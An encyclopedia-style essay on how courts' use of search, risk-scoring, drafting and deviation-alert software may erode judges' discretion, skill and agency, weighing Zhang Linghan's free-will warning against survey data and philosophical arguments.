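# Loss of human agency through dependence on judicial technology

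## The warning about technology in the courts, and what courts now use

Judicial technology is software that supplies, shapes or checks part of a judge's decision. Examples include search engines for past rulings, formulas that score how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and programs that draft judgments. Courts adopt such software mainly to get through their caseloads and make rulings more consistent. Lawyers disagree about how it affects judges and the people whose affairs end up in court. In 2022 Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing, warned that people will gradually lose their free will as dependence on technology grows.

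### Where the claim comes from

Zhang published the argument in a Chinese journal, *Law and Social Development*. It reached English readers through Chen's article in the South China Morning Post. *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* presented criticism of this kind alongside a glowing official account. Xu Jianfeng, director of the information centre of China's Supreme People's Court, had just reported with colleagues that the country's "smart court" system reached the desk of every working judge. By the court's own figures, the system had cut the average judge's workload by more than a third and saved citizens 1.7 billion working hours between 2019 and 2021.

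Zhang had several complaints. The Decoder, a technology news site that summarised the newspaper's story, leads with the one about judicial discretion, the range of outcomes among which the law lets the judge choose. Zhang held that the system narrows this range and gives less weight to a judge's individual judgement, experience and training. Zhang allowed that rulings might become somewhat fairer and quicker as a result, but objected to the dependence on technology and loss of free will that would come with it. Zhang also said that courts should be "alert to the erosion of judicial power by technology companies and capital".

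Judges can lose discretion without becoming dependent on technology. A legislature that fixes a mandatory sentence takes away discretion without any software, and the judge who applies it may fully understand what she is doing and why. Another judge may keep all her legal discretion but be unable to use it without a machine's help. Showing that judges have less discretion is therefore not enough to support the claim about free will, which requires that they depend on the technology.

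The warning also reaches English readers through a newspaper's translation, and its meaning depends on which Chinese term Zhang used. 自由意志 is free will in the philosophical sense, which any person might have or lack. Chinese lawyers also use 自由裁量, discretion, and 自由心证, the principle that a judge weighs evidence by inner conviction and not by fixed rules of proof. Writing in the same journal two years after Zhang, Fan (2024), in *被敞视的法官* ("The Judge under Constant View"), suspects that standard evidence guides and automatic extraction of evidence pull courts away from free conviction. *结构功能主义视角下人工智能司法的张力与进路调适*, another Chinese article, on the tensions of AI in the courts, criticizes the weakening of 法官主体地位, roughly the judge's standing as the one who decides. If Zhang meant something like these legal concepts, the warning is about a public office, but if Zhang meant 自由意志, it is about human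 beings in general and needs much more support. The English accounts don't establish which Zhang meant.

Retelling has also made the requirement on judges sound stricter. The Decoder's summary first says that Chinese judges consult the system before they pass sentence, but a few paragraphs later it says they must follow the system's advice or explain in writing why they did not. The free-will claim looks much stronger if judges must follow the advice than if they must only consult the system.

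Judges elsewhere have voiced parts of the same worry without mentioning free will. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, while a justice of the California Supreme Court, told a judicial conference that people would rely on AI too readily even when it was faulty, which Stanford Law School lists as the first of his worries. In England, Dame Victoria Sharp, president of the King's Bench Division of the High Court, warned that big technology firms could compromise judicial independence if the courts came to depend on a small number of AI systems, according to Legal Futures' *Senior judge warns AI could compromise judicial independence*. Rozenberg's *Intelligence v Independence* quotes her explanation of how this could happen: courts may buy and evaluate the tools mainly for efficiency, and managerial aims then take precedence over the constitutional job of judging. Zheng (2025), in *科技企业参与人工智能司法应用及其规制*,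 a study of technology firms' part in judicial AI, thinks that much of this has already happened in China. Firms that nominally develop and maintain court systems also act, in practice, as processors of court data, controllers of procedure and participants in adjudication.

### Four kinds of tool

The first use is search, in which a judge or clerk types a question and gets back statutes and past rulings, or the system reads the electronic case file and suggests them automatically. China has gone far with automatic suggestions, helped by having electronic files for about 91% of new cases in 2021, by the official count. According to further official counts cited by Fan, at the end of that year 3,256 courts had systems that could automatically send similar cases to the judge, and 3,191 had systems that helped compile a report of the search. These counts measure what the software could do, not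 how often judges opened the list of similar cases or read past the top of it.

Retrieval may start before a case reaches court. Wu and Lin, writing in January 2026 in the European Chinese Law Research Hub's *Smart Courts, Smart Governance Series*, describe a Shanghai prosecutor handling a theft case with a system that analyses the evidence, recommends similar cases from a database of millions and suggests whether to detain the suspect. Whether two cases are similar is a legal question, though people tend to treat retrieval as clerical help. Two thefts may match in value but differ in motive, and someone has to decide which matters. With a retrieval system, a formula determines this before the judge has looked at the case.

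When deciding whether to keep a defendant in custody, a court may use a risk assessment tool, which is a formula or model that scores how likely the defendant is to reoffend or miss court. Some US state courts use COMPAS, a tool from the American company Northpointe that works from the defendant's criminal file and an interview. Teaching slides from Sichuan University (2023) put its claimed accuracy at up to 70%, which would leave at least three predictions in ten wrong. National Magazine's *Keeping humans in the loop* reported that some Canadian provinces had considered such tools for bail, and asked how to stop lawyers and judges from rubber-stamping the software's output. A judge given only a score has very little basis for disagreeing with it, unlike a judge given a list of past cases she can read.

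Drafting tools write text for the ruling. Older ones fill in a template. For simple matters such as dangerous driving or small loans, according to the Sichuan University slides, software extracts the parties, claims and facts from the file and puts them into a standard form, producing a short judgment at one click. Newer, generative tools use a large language model, a program that composes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, so they can write reasons for a case that fits no template. A district court in Zhuhai, in Guangdong province, began using such a platform on 29 September 2024. Zheng describes its model as the first of its kind that a Chinese court at the lowest level had developed and trained. Language models "do not reason as lawyers or judges reason", Sharp said in the lecture that Rozenberg reported. Their output still reads like reasoning, and a tired judge at the end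 of a long list of cases may find it good enough.

The last of the four kinds, the deviation alert, is an automatic warning that a draft judgment differs from earlier rulings the system treats as similar. According to Fan, the software uses data on similar cases to build a model of the expected ruling, compares the judge's draft with it, and issues a warning if the gap is large. The alert is meant to help the court's president and division heads supervise, so the judge's superiors hear of the departure too. This makes it the only one of the four that a judge cannot ignore in private, as she could a list of cases or a generated draft. Chinese courts also run many alerts that have nothing to do with outcomes. For example, an integrity system in the city of Taizhou tracks 60 risk indicators and colours its warnings red, yellow or blue.

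### Who decides

All these tools are decision support, meaning that the software advises, drafts or checks, and a person formally decides. A judge who departs from the tool's recommendation overrides it. In a fully automated decision, no person decides, at least at the first stage. A 2019 press report said Estonia planned such a system, in which an algorithm would decide contract claims of up to €7,000 from the uploaded documents and the loser could appeal to a human judge. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* opens with this report, but whether Estonia ever had the plan is disputed.

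China's stated policy is that AI should support judges. The Supreme People's Court's 2022 opinions on the use of AI in the courts, *关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见*, set a target for 2025 of a fairly complete system that would assist judges and noticeably lighten their routine work. By 2030, the system is to provide high-level assistance throughout the whole process of a case. Luo (2026) reports in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* that such systems in China can already manage cases, help judges draft opinions and even suggest sentences.

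Whether a decision counts as supported or automated depends on who signs it, regardless of how much of the deciding that person did. A judge who signs a generated draft after two minutes has legally made a human decision, just as a colleague who spent two days on hers has. Zhang warns of courts where judges keep the right to override but no longer have the capacity, or perhaps the inclination, to use it, a problem that a ban on automated judgments would not address.

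### What judges report using

The most careful recent figures come from the US federal courts. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample of 502 from the 1,738 serving bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, with each group represented in proportion to its size. They emailed these judges a five-minute questionnaire in December 2025 and received 112 responses. Northwestern University announced the result as *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). That title is fair in the limited sense that more than 60% of respondents had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their work as a judge.

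About 22% of respondents used an AI tool daily or weekly, and just under 20% monthly. Another 20% or so, about a third of the adopters, used one "rarely". The remaining 38.4% ticked "never" for every tool. AI research features in Westlaw, a legal database that many judges already had, were the most common choice, ahead of ChatGPT.

The American federal judges surveyed used AI mainly for research. Of the 110 who answered the question about tasks, 30% used it for legal research and 15.5% for reviewing documents. Only two judges (1.8%) used it to draft documents filed in cases, five (4.5%) to "inform decisions" and two (1.8%) to "make decisions". Use by clerks and other staff was a little higher, at about 40% for research, and a few judges admitted that they did not know what their staff did.

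When asked what they used AI for, 51% of judges said that they did not use it in their work at all, though only 38.4% had ticked "never". Fifteen of them had said in answer to an earlier question that they used at least one of the listed tools (seven rarely, five monthly and three weekly). Jaitley and colleagues suggest an oversight, or use so infrequent that the judges forgot it. Some judges may also not think of a search tool that uses AI as AI, and one respondent asked whether text prediction counted. It is hard for people to monitor their reliance on a tool when they don't notice they are using it.

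The figures are uncertain, mostly for reasons the researchers give themselves. Judges with strong views on AI may have been more willing to answer, or less. Some may have underreported their use, since few people like to tell a researcher that a machine makes their decisions. Only six appeals judges replied, too few to draw conclusions about appeals courts. Sampling error on the headline figure is about nine percentage points either way, but non-response could distort it far more. The share of users in the full sample would be 14% if none of the 390 judges who did not reply had ever used AI, and 91% if all of them had. The true share is presumably far from both extremes, but the survey cannot show where it lies. The list of tools also left out risk scores, and a single survey cannot show a trend.

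The American numbers also can't be compared directly with the Chinese ones. Fan counted courts and the functions built into the software judges use for their daily work, while Jaitley and colleagues counted the habits of individuals for whom the tools were mostly optional. A Chinese judge may use none of the functions available to her, and an American judge may keep ChatGPT open all day even if her court provides no tools.

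### The argument in five premises

A fifth of judges use a search tool every week. It would take five further premises to conclude from this that a people will lose its free will.

1. Courts hand over more and more of the work of deciding to judicial technology.
2. Judges follow the tools.
3. Judges lose the ability to decide unaided, or never gain it.
4. Courts then cannot withdraw the tools or correct them.
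5. This is a loss of agency that matters.

Premise 1 is about a trend in the use of technology for deciding cases. Surveys repeated every year or two would test it, provided that judges were asked which tasks they use the tools for and not only which tools they use. If judges used them only for transcription and checking citations, the premise would fail however many judges did so. Legal research is hard to classify because choosing the authorities is part of deciding a case. Use in the federal courts already gives the premise some support if research counts as deciding, but that support shrinks to a handful of respondents if research counts as clerical work.

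It is hard to measure whether judges defer to the tools, meaning that they adopt a tool's answer because the tool gave it. Agreement does not prove deference, because two competent readers of the same file will usually agree anyway. A low rate of overrides, by itself, is equally consistent with a deferential judge and a good tool. Researchers need to know what the judge would have decided alone. They can approximate this in experiments by showing advice to some judges and not to others, or by planting wrong advice. Court records can help where some courts got a tool earlier than others.

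Premise 3 covers both deskilling, in which people lose an ability because a machine now does the work that exercised it, and never-skilling, in which newcomers fail to acquire the ability because a machine does the work that used to teach it. The test for either is to take the tool away and measure what people can do, ideally against their own earlier work or against colleagues who never had the tool. Some of the judges who answered Jaitley and colleagues brought up skill atrophy unprompted, which shows only that the fear exists. Another respondent told of a law clerk who wrote a memo, then out of curiosity asked an AI tool for one on the same question; ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake. Anyone can catch a fake case by looking it up, but if a memo cites eleven real cases and misses the one that matters, the clerk can catch the omission only by having done the research, or enough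 of it in the past to suspect that something is wrong.

That is also how lost skill would contribute to premise 4, since a court can correct a tool only if somebody there can still tell when it errs. Money and staffing can also create dependence, which here means that a person or a court can no longer do the work acceptably without the tool. If a tool cut a court's workload by a third, as official Chinese claims have it, and the court filled the freed hours with new cases, the same judges would handle 50% more cases. To give up the tool, the court would then have to hire 50% more judges or let the queue grow. *Cyborg Justice* calls the general condition "technological-legal lock-in". The best evidence would come from courts or public agencies that have dropped a tool, and would show how long it took, how much it cost, and whether the work got worse. A few cheap and uneventful withdrawals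 would seriously weaken this premise.

Judges might defer to a tool without losing any skill, and a court could then fix the problem by changing its habits or switching the tool off. Zhang warns of a gradual and lasting loss, so the warning depends on premises 3 and 4, which surveys of use don't help establish.

No measurement will establish premise 5, and even whether the change is for better or worse is open to argument. The dissertation *Smart courts, smart justice?* traces China's reform to a belief that automation will turn the administration of justice into a real science and so make adjudication fairer and more efficient. For someone who believes that, giving a judge less room for personal judgement is an improvement, and her lost skills matter no more than losing the ability to use logarithm tables. To answer, Zhang's side has to explain what a judge's own judgement is good for besides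 getting the result right. It also has to explain whose agency is at stake, because the sentence that made the warning famous is about people, most of whom are never judges.

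## What agency, judgement and free will mean for a judge

Zhang's warning about free will could refer to at least five different losses. A judge might lose free will in the metaphysical sense, her autonomy, her judgement or her legal discretion. A society might lose its collective power to decide how courts apply its law. A tool may take away one of these without affecting the others.

### Five possible losses

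In the metaphysical debate about free will, philosophers ask whether anyone can choose freely if determinism is true, meaning that earlier causes settle every event. Court software does not affect the answer. If determinism is true and rules out free will, judges already lacked it before courts used computers. If people do choose freely, a judge who has read a risk score is as free as one who has read a prosecutor's brief. Some philosophers define free will more modestly, as the capacity to weigh reasons and act on them. A tool could weaken that capacity, but the terms "autonomy" and "judgement" already cover that loss.

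Tamez and Symons (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, similarly distinguish two kinds of dignity. Every human being has an intrinsic dignity that no technology can lower. The dignity of a judge's office can fall, because it depends on her role, her conduct and other people's respect. Metaphysical free will is like intrinsic dignity in that technology cannot reduce it, so it is a poor fit for a warning about gradual loss, unlike the other four candidates, which can all diminish by degrees.

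Autonomy means acting on reasons one has assessed and accepts as one's own, and a judge may do this in one decision but not in the next. Judgement is the ability to weigh the facts and reasons of a particular case where no rule settles it, and a judge keeps this ability even when she isn't using it. If she signs six generated drafts without reading them, she has not decided those cases autonomously, but afterwards she could still weigh the same files as well as ever, and the law still offers her the same choice of outcomes.

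A judge who has lost her judgement but kept her autonomy is harder to imagine. She might have trained with a drafting tool and never learned to weigh conflicting testimony. Knowing this, she studied the tool's record and decided to rely on the tool. That decision is her own, but she cannot assess the reasons for the verdict, so her autonomy extends only to choosing an adviser.

A judge's discretion comes from the law, so lawmakers can withdraw or restore it without changing the judge's abilities. The US Federal Sentencing Guidelines, which date from the 1980s, were binding on judges until the Supreme Court made them advisory in *U.S. v. Booker*. Studies cited by Tamez and Symons find that judges still rely on them heavily, and so seem to have made limited use of the discretion they regained. This is an example of anchoring, in which the first number a person sees draws their later estimate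 towards it.

The collective power belongs to citizens and to the institutions that act for them, such as legislatures and appeal courts. Suppose every court in a country buys its search tool from one firm, and the firm changes the formula to match thefts mainly by the value stolen and less by motive. Each judge may read the cases on her list carefully and reach her own view. Sentences for theft could still shift across the country, though no legislator or appeal court chose the shift or could easily discover it.

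### Free evaluation of evidence

The Chinese terms for free will and for the free evaluation of evidence (自由心证) begin with the same word, "free". *我国司法人工智能建设的问题与应对* (2018), an article on the problems of building AI for Chinese courts, describes how a judge should apply the principle of free evaluation. She forms a direct impression of the evidence at the hearing, then uses experience, reason and conscience to decide how much each item proves and what happened.

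Under the opposite system, statutory proof, the law fixes the weight of each piece of evidence and the judge only has to add them up. The article's example is the Carolina, an old German criminal code, which counted a confession as full proof and the testimony of one witness as half. A court without a confession therefore needed at least two witnesses to convict.

Free evaluation is thus freedom from a certain kind of legal rule and has nothing to do with determinism. A legislature can narrow it by statute, and the article argues that China's has. The criminal procedure law it quotes requires that evidence support every fact bearing on conviction or sentence, that this evidence be verified by legal procedure, and that the evidence as a whole exclude reasonable doubt. A Chinese judge who feels certain of the defendant's guilt must still satisfy these conditions.

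The article warns that software will bring back statutory proof, because a program that evaluates evidence has only the rules people gave it and will give a confession or a witness whatever weight those rules prescribe. This describes an evidence checklist well but a large language model badly. Such a model contains no rule that one witness counts as half a proof. The weight it gives to evidence changes with the context, and nobody specified it. A judge who adopts the model's assessment avoids the fixed weights of medieval law, but she relies on weights that neither she nor the legislature chose.

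The article also points out that free evaluation goes with two rules about hearings: the judge must have direct contact with the parties and witnesses, and they must present their case orally in court. Software that works from the file satisfies neither rule. This objection has held up better over time than the one about fixed weights, because a program that reads transcripts well still has no direct contact with the people in the case.

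As a remedy, the 2018 article proposes that software first estimate the weight of each item of evidence, and that the judge then review the estimates, correct them and note her reasons. But seeing the software's figure before she has settled on her own could anchor her judgement to it. If she recorded her view of the evidence before opening the software's estimate, she would keep more of what the principle protects, though she would save less time.

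### The alert that stayed silent

People often assume that a person deserves moral blame or credit for an act only if she could have done otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities*, both sides in the debate about determinism usually took this principle for granted until about fifty years ago. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt set out to refute it.

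*Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) gives a famous example in which a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain act and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will force him to do it by a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with his brain. But Jones decides on the act for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black's plan had no part in why he acted. Frankfurt adds in a footnote that a machine programmed to do what Black does could take his place.

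A deviation alert comes close to being that machine. Suppose a judge weighs the evidence in a theft case and drafts a sentence of fourteen months. The system's expected range is twelve to sixteen months, so no alert appears. If she had drafted six months, an alert would have appeared. Suppose also that the system would then have blocked the judgment until she brought it within the range, which goes beyond what Chinese accounts of these alerts describe. She could not have issued a six-month sentence, but she is still fully responsible for the fourteen-month one, and she could not excuse herself to the defendant by blaming software that had no influence on her.

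The judge has more freedom than Jones, however. Black would have stopped Jones from even deciding otherwise, whereas an alert responds to a draft that the judge has already written. She can always decide on six months, and a blocking system only keeps her decision from taking effect. If the alert just warns her and informs her superiors, she can also issue the judgment, though she may face a penalty. Frankfurt considers a parallel objection, that a threatened man can still defy the threat and accept the penalty, so strictly speaking he could have done otherwise. If the judge's penalty is an awkward talk with the head of her division, she is responsible even on the principle that Frankfurt rejects.

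She also knows about the alert. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, a set of course notes on a voting version of the example, lists among its conditions that Jones does not know about the device and that it plays no causal role. A judge who knows the expected range may start from it. Before introducing Black, Frankfurt's paper describes several men who have each decided to do something when someone threatens them with a harsh penalty unless they do it. A stubborn man ignores the threat. A frightened one forgets his own decision and obeys out of terror. A reasonable man would have given in to the threat, but acts on the decision he had already made. Frankfurt holds the stubborn and reasonable men responsible for the act, but not the frightened one.

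Their counterparts in court are a judge who ignores the range, a judge who drafts to fit it, and a judge who takes it seriously but reaches fourteen months through the evidence. None of them sets off an alert, so the court's log looks the same for all three. Frankfurt concedes that even an observer of the reasonable man would find it very difficult to know what moved him. A court's president therefore can't tell from a low rate of alerts whether the judges are thinking for themselves.

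Frankfurt replaces the old principle with a narrower one, that a person is not responsible for what he did if he did it only because he could not have done otherwise. This excuses a judge who wants to impose six months and enters twelve solely because the software accepts nothing lower, but not a judge whose intended sentence happened to fall within the range the software allows.

Responsibility is only part of what matters to defendants. If the judge hears a hundred thefts a year and would, after reflection, go below the range in eight, a system that blocks those sentences leaves her responsible for the other ninety-two, but eight defendants serve longer than she thinks right. Fischer (1982), in *Responsibility and Control*, accepts that Frankfurt's cases separate responsibility from control, but denies that they show responsibility is consistent with determinism. The cases therefore resolve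 neither the metaphysical dispute nor the practical problem that the outcomes no longer depend on what the judge thinks.

Fischer and Mark Ravizza later proposed a test for responsibility that does not depend on whether the person had alternatives. The process that actually produced the decision must respond to reasons. To check this, one keeps the way the person decides fixed and varies the facts. She must be able to recognise good reasons for deciding differently, in a pattern that makes sense, and must act on them in at least some of the varied cases. The process must also be her own. Writers on meaningful human control ask a related question about people and machines taken together.

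In the theft case, the test is whether the sentence would have been lighter if the defendant had stolen medicine for a sick child. A judge who weighed the file would probably notice the difference, but a judge who copied the software's number would give a lighter sentence only if the software produced a lower number.

### Agreeing with a tool and following precedent

A careful judge who thinks each case through and always agrees with a reliable tool should be a little worried by her record, even though she seems to be a model of autonomy. If the tool is wrong in five cases out of a hundred and she agrees with it in all hundred, she caught none of the errors. She may make the same mistakes as the tool, or she may read its answer first and then find reasons for it. Her autonomy depends on what she would do if she had a good reason to disagree, and one way to test this is to give her a file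 in which the tool's answer is plainly wrong.

A judge who signs whatever the tool proposes without thinking is deferring to it in the strict sense. Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, argues that a habit of obeying legitimate law serves people better than treating the law as a reason to disregard their own reasons. Habits save time and can reduce the influence of bias. Applied to court software, the argument supports a judge who signs routine drafts by habit only if she still notices when something looks wrong, and stops.

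A judge who follows binding precedent may have less discretion than either of them. She must apply a higher court's ruling on the same point even if she thinks it mistaken. But she first has to decide whether her case is the same in the respects that matter, and lawyers often argue that it isn't. She can also read the higher court's reasons, and the law gave that court the power to bind her. She follows the ruling because the law requires it, which is a reason she understands and accepts. She therefore exercises autonomy and judgement even though she has very little discretion, unlike the colleague who signs without thinking, who exercises neither despite having plenty of it.

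### The case for deferring

The comparison so far assumes that a judge should think for herself. A defender of judicial technology can challenge that assumption with two well-known philosophical theories. One is the service conception of authority, by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, on which authorities exist to help people do what they already have reason to do. The other is the extended mind, a theory by Andy Clark and David Chalmers on which objects outside the head can be part of a person's thinking. Together they support an argument like this:

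1. A judge ought to reach the decisions that the law and the facts support.
2. It is rational to follow an authority when this brings one closer to the reasons that already apply than one's own attempts would.
3. For some kinds of case, a tool comes closer than the judge does unaided.
4. In those cases she should adopt its answer in place of her own weighing.
5. A reliable tool that she uses constantly is part of her own thinking anyway.
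6. Reliance on good tools therefore costs her no agency.

The second premise is Raz's normal justification thesis. The fourth follows his view that an authority's directive replaces the reasons it rests on and is not simply added to them. An example shows why that could make sense. A tool and a judge each predict whether defendants will return to court. The tool is right in 90 cases out of 100 and the judge in 80, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 26 cases, of which the tool is right in 18 and the judge in 8. If she always follows her own view she gets 80 right, if she picks a side at random whenever they disagree she gets 85, and if she always defers she gets 90. She can beat 90 only by overriding the tool in cases where she is more likely right than wrong, and she would reach 98 if she could identify all eight cases where she is right and the tool is wrong.

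The defender bases the fifth premise on *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). Its main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They say four features make the case clear: Otto consults the notebook constantly, he can get at the information easily, he automatically endorses it when he reads it, and he consciously endorsed it in the past. They regard the last as arguable. They also allow that a spouse, a secretary or an accountant might hold some of a person's beliefs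 in this way.

If Clark and Chalmers are right, a judge who cannot work without her database is no more diminished than one who cannot work without her memory. They observe that removing the external part lowers competence, just as removing part of the brain would. Dependence alone does not prove a loss of agency, and Zhang's side should probably concede this, since judges have depended on law libraries for centuries.

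### What a judge owes, and who can change the tool

The anarchist philosopher Robert Wolff took the most sweeping view, that all authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur, 2024) contrasts this claim with Raz's conception of authority. On Wolff's view, a judge who defers to a tool gives up her autonomy however accurate the tool is. But a judge who obeys a precedent or a statute gives up hers too, so Wolff's argument is little use as an objection to software in particular.

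The third premise is easier to attack, because a judge often can't know whether it is true. On Raz's account, people must be able to form reliable beliefs that an authority is legitimate before they are justified in following it. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, doubts that they generally can. This is especially hard for courts. Nobody learns whether a defendant kept in custody would have returned to court, and no later event would prove that a sentence of fourteen months was right. The figures of 90 and 80 in the example depend on a kind of scoring that isn't possible for most judicial decisions.

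Accuracy alone would not give a tool authority over a judge. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that doing better by following someone's directives is the wrong kind of reason for granting that person authority. It may be foolish to ignore excellent advice from a neighbour who understands pensions, but she has no standing to demand obedience. Similarly, a tool's accuracy gives a judge a reason to consult it, but a court needs some further justification to discipline her for overriding it.

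The first premise is also incomplete, because it treats reaching the right decision as a judge's whole duty, when she arguably owes the parties her own assessment as well. Someone who promises to read a friend's manuscript doesn't keep the promise by forwarding a reliable reviewer's report. Tamez and Symons tie the standing of judges to their role as people who give reasons, and fear that ready-made answers will turn them into overseers of machine output. If a judge defers to the software, its recommendation is the true explanation of her ruling, and the written reasons she signs are not. Raz's theory leaves room for a duty to make her own assessment, because he held that following an authority is justified only where getting the answer right matters more than deciding for oneself, which may not be true of judging.

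The duty has limits. Tamez and Symons note that judges do not explain every ruling and that courts accept verdicts from juries that deliberate in secret. The parties seem to expect that an identifiable person or group has considered their case through a procedure they can trust. Some may prefer a better decision even if no one has considered their case. Whether parties are entitled to a human judge is a separate dispute.

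Court software is a poor fit for the conditions that make Otto's notebook part of his extended mind. Otto wrote the entries himself, whereas no judge has read, let alone endorsed, the millions of rulings in a database. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) finds a further mismatch, since the user must endorse the contents automatically and a language model's output should not be endorsed that way. A judge who checks the output is therefore consulting the model, not extending her mind with it. A judge who accepts it unchecked is closer to Otto, but she is also signing without thinking, so she may be deciding badly even if the tool is part of her mind.

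Clark seems to agree that more is needed. *Doom Researching* (2026) reports that he has applied the theory to generative AI and called for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning critical practices that keep delegated thinking from degrading the thinker. Other philosophers have rejected the theory since it first appeared, arguing that a tool may be coupled to a mind without being part of it. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that disrupting a system people actively reason with requires justification, and that we can see this without settling the dispute. A court that suddenly withdrew a tool would owe its judges an explanation on either view.

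For judges, the most important difference is who can change the tool. Clark and Chalmers reply to a version of this worry by saying that someone might interfere with Otto's notebook, but a surgeon might also interfere with Inga's brain, and the mere possibility does not deprive either of them of a belief. With software, other people routinely make changes. The firm that maintains it can issue an update, and the 2018 article lists deceptive methods, including hidden back doors, secret changes to the algorithm's rules and technical explanations that disguise what a developer has done. A single change can affect every judge who uses the system at the same time, and they may all be unable to see it.

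Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes have the same moral significance as interfering with the person. If the tool really is part of the judge, a company that quietly changes the software is also changing the judge. Their theory was supposed to show that dependence is harmless, but it strengthens Zhang's other complaint, about the power of technology companies over the courts.

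None of these replies fully addresses Zhang's warning as it applies to people outside the courts. They have a stake in the collective power to decide how courts apply the law, and Raz's theory is weakest on this point. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, argues that the normal justification thesis fails as a test of whether a democratic authority is legitimate. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, likewise denies that the service conception can explain where democratic authority comes from. If they are right, better decisions alone do not make up for a loss of public control. A legislature that debates a sentencing formula, publishes it and can repeal it has exercised that control, even if the formula leaves judges almost no discretion. But if a supplier changes an unpublished formula overnight, the sentences may improve and citizens will still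 have lost some control over how the law is applied.

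## How dependence could grow without anyone choosing it

No legislature is likely to vote to make its judges dependent on software. If people lose their freedom gradually, as Zhang warns, dependence has to come from smaller decisions that each look sensible and have some other purpose. Sociologists and philosophers of technology have offered explanations of this kind for more than a century. Most of their theories were about factories, government offices or whole societies, and none supports all five premises of the argument.

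### Why efficient methods spread

The German sociologist Max Weber saw modern history as a process of rationalisation, in which people reorganise social life around calculable rules and efficient means. In his chapter on bureaucracy in the anthology *The Anthropology of the State*, he argues that bureaucracies spread mainly because trained, full-time officials working from written files are faster, more precise and often cheaper than local notables who govern in their spare time. In a speech in Vienna, *Max Weber on Social "Bureaucratization"* (1909), he said this superiority was as clear as that of machine tools over manual work.

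Weber's chapter also describes an unflattering picture of the modern judge as an automaton that takes in legal papers and fees at the top and delivers a verdict at the bottom, with reasons read off from the statute book. He reports that people angrily reject this picture, and suspects they do so because a fully bureaucratic justice would come fairly close to it. Part of the pressure toward such a system comes from the public. Equality before the law requires officials to apply general rules rather than hand out favours, and businesses want predictable rulings. A deviation alert serves both demands.

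Weber's theory supports premise 1, that courts hand over more and more of the work of deciding. A court that values speed and uniformity always has a reason to adopt whatever provides more of them. But the theory does not support premise 3, the loss of skill, because Weber thought that specialised officials became more expert through constant practice.

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul extended the idea from offices to everything people do. He defined "technique" as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" (quoted on P2P Foundation's *Technological Society* page). His most radical claim is that people no longer choose among techniques but only compare results and take the most efficient method, which a machine could do as well. Suppose a court's purchasing committee tests two drafting tools and buys the one that produces acceptable judgments sooner.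 The members have voted, but on Ellul's view the test results determined the purchase, and buying neither tool was never a serious option. His argument also supports premise 1, although it assumes that the committee cares only about efficiency.

### How goals and skills adjust to the tool

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, discusses Ellul at length in *Autonomous Technology* and adds an idea he calls reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. His clearest example is the standardised entrance exam for American colleges. The exam could measure only what students could show by filling in squares with a pencil, so schools taught that. An official of the testing organisation reported that teachers feared schools would stop valuing writing if the exam did not test it.

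Court software can measure how many cases a judge closes and how much her sentences differ from earlier ones, but it cannot easily measure whether she listened to the defendant. If her superiors assess her by these numbers, everyone in the court may gradually come to define good judging as speed and consistency. This reverse adaptation mostly supports premise 4, that courts cannot withdraw or correct the tools, because a court that defines good judging as whatever the tool does well will see no reason to give it up.

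The American Marxist Harry Braverman examined who holds the knowledge that work requires. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), he studied the methods of Frederick Taylor, the engineer who founded "scientific management". A machinist in Taylor's day decided for himself how to cut a piece of metal. Taylor identified twelve variables in that decision, including the hardness of the metal, the depth of the cut and the speed of the machine. He ran at least 30,000 tests over 26 years to work out how they interact, then put the results into a kind of slide rule that gave the best combination. Machinists then had to follow instructions derived from the tests, even when they would have chosen differently from experience.

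Braverman calls this the separation of conception from execution, meaning that one group plans the work and another carries it out. He says managers can divide mental work in the same way. The designers of a deviation alert do something similar when they use past rulings to work out roughly what a judgment should contain before the judge writes it.

This supports premise 3, with a qualification. Taylor removed the need for the machinists' knowledge, but a man who had run a lathe for twenty years did not forget how when the instructions arrived. The larger loss would come from never-skilling rather than deskilling, because apprentices who had only ever followed instructions would not have learned the skill.

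Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, extends the worry from craft skills to moral ones. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014), she argues that practical wisdom depends on moral skills, which people have to cultivate, and that new technologies may stop them from doing so. In *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, Green applies this argument to AI. He expects people who delegate decisions to it to lose their skill at moral decisions through lack of practice, unless they make an effort to keep it. Sentencing is partly a moral decision, so the argument extends naturally to judges. However, Vallor's examples are automated weapons, new media and social robots, and she also thinks gains in moral skill are possible.

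### Why the state might answer to people less

*The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), by the Irish legal philosopher John Danaher, uses "algocracy", a term from earlier work in sociology, for government organised around algorithms. Officials still make the decisions, but algorithms collect and arrange the data they rely on, which limits how people can take part in public decisions or understand them. The threat comes from a reasonable argument. If good outcomes make a public decision legitimate, and an algorithm is better than people at finding them, then it seems right to give the algorithm more authority.

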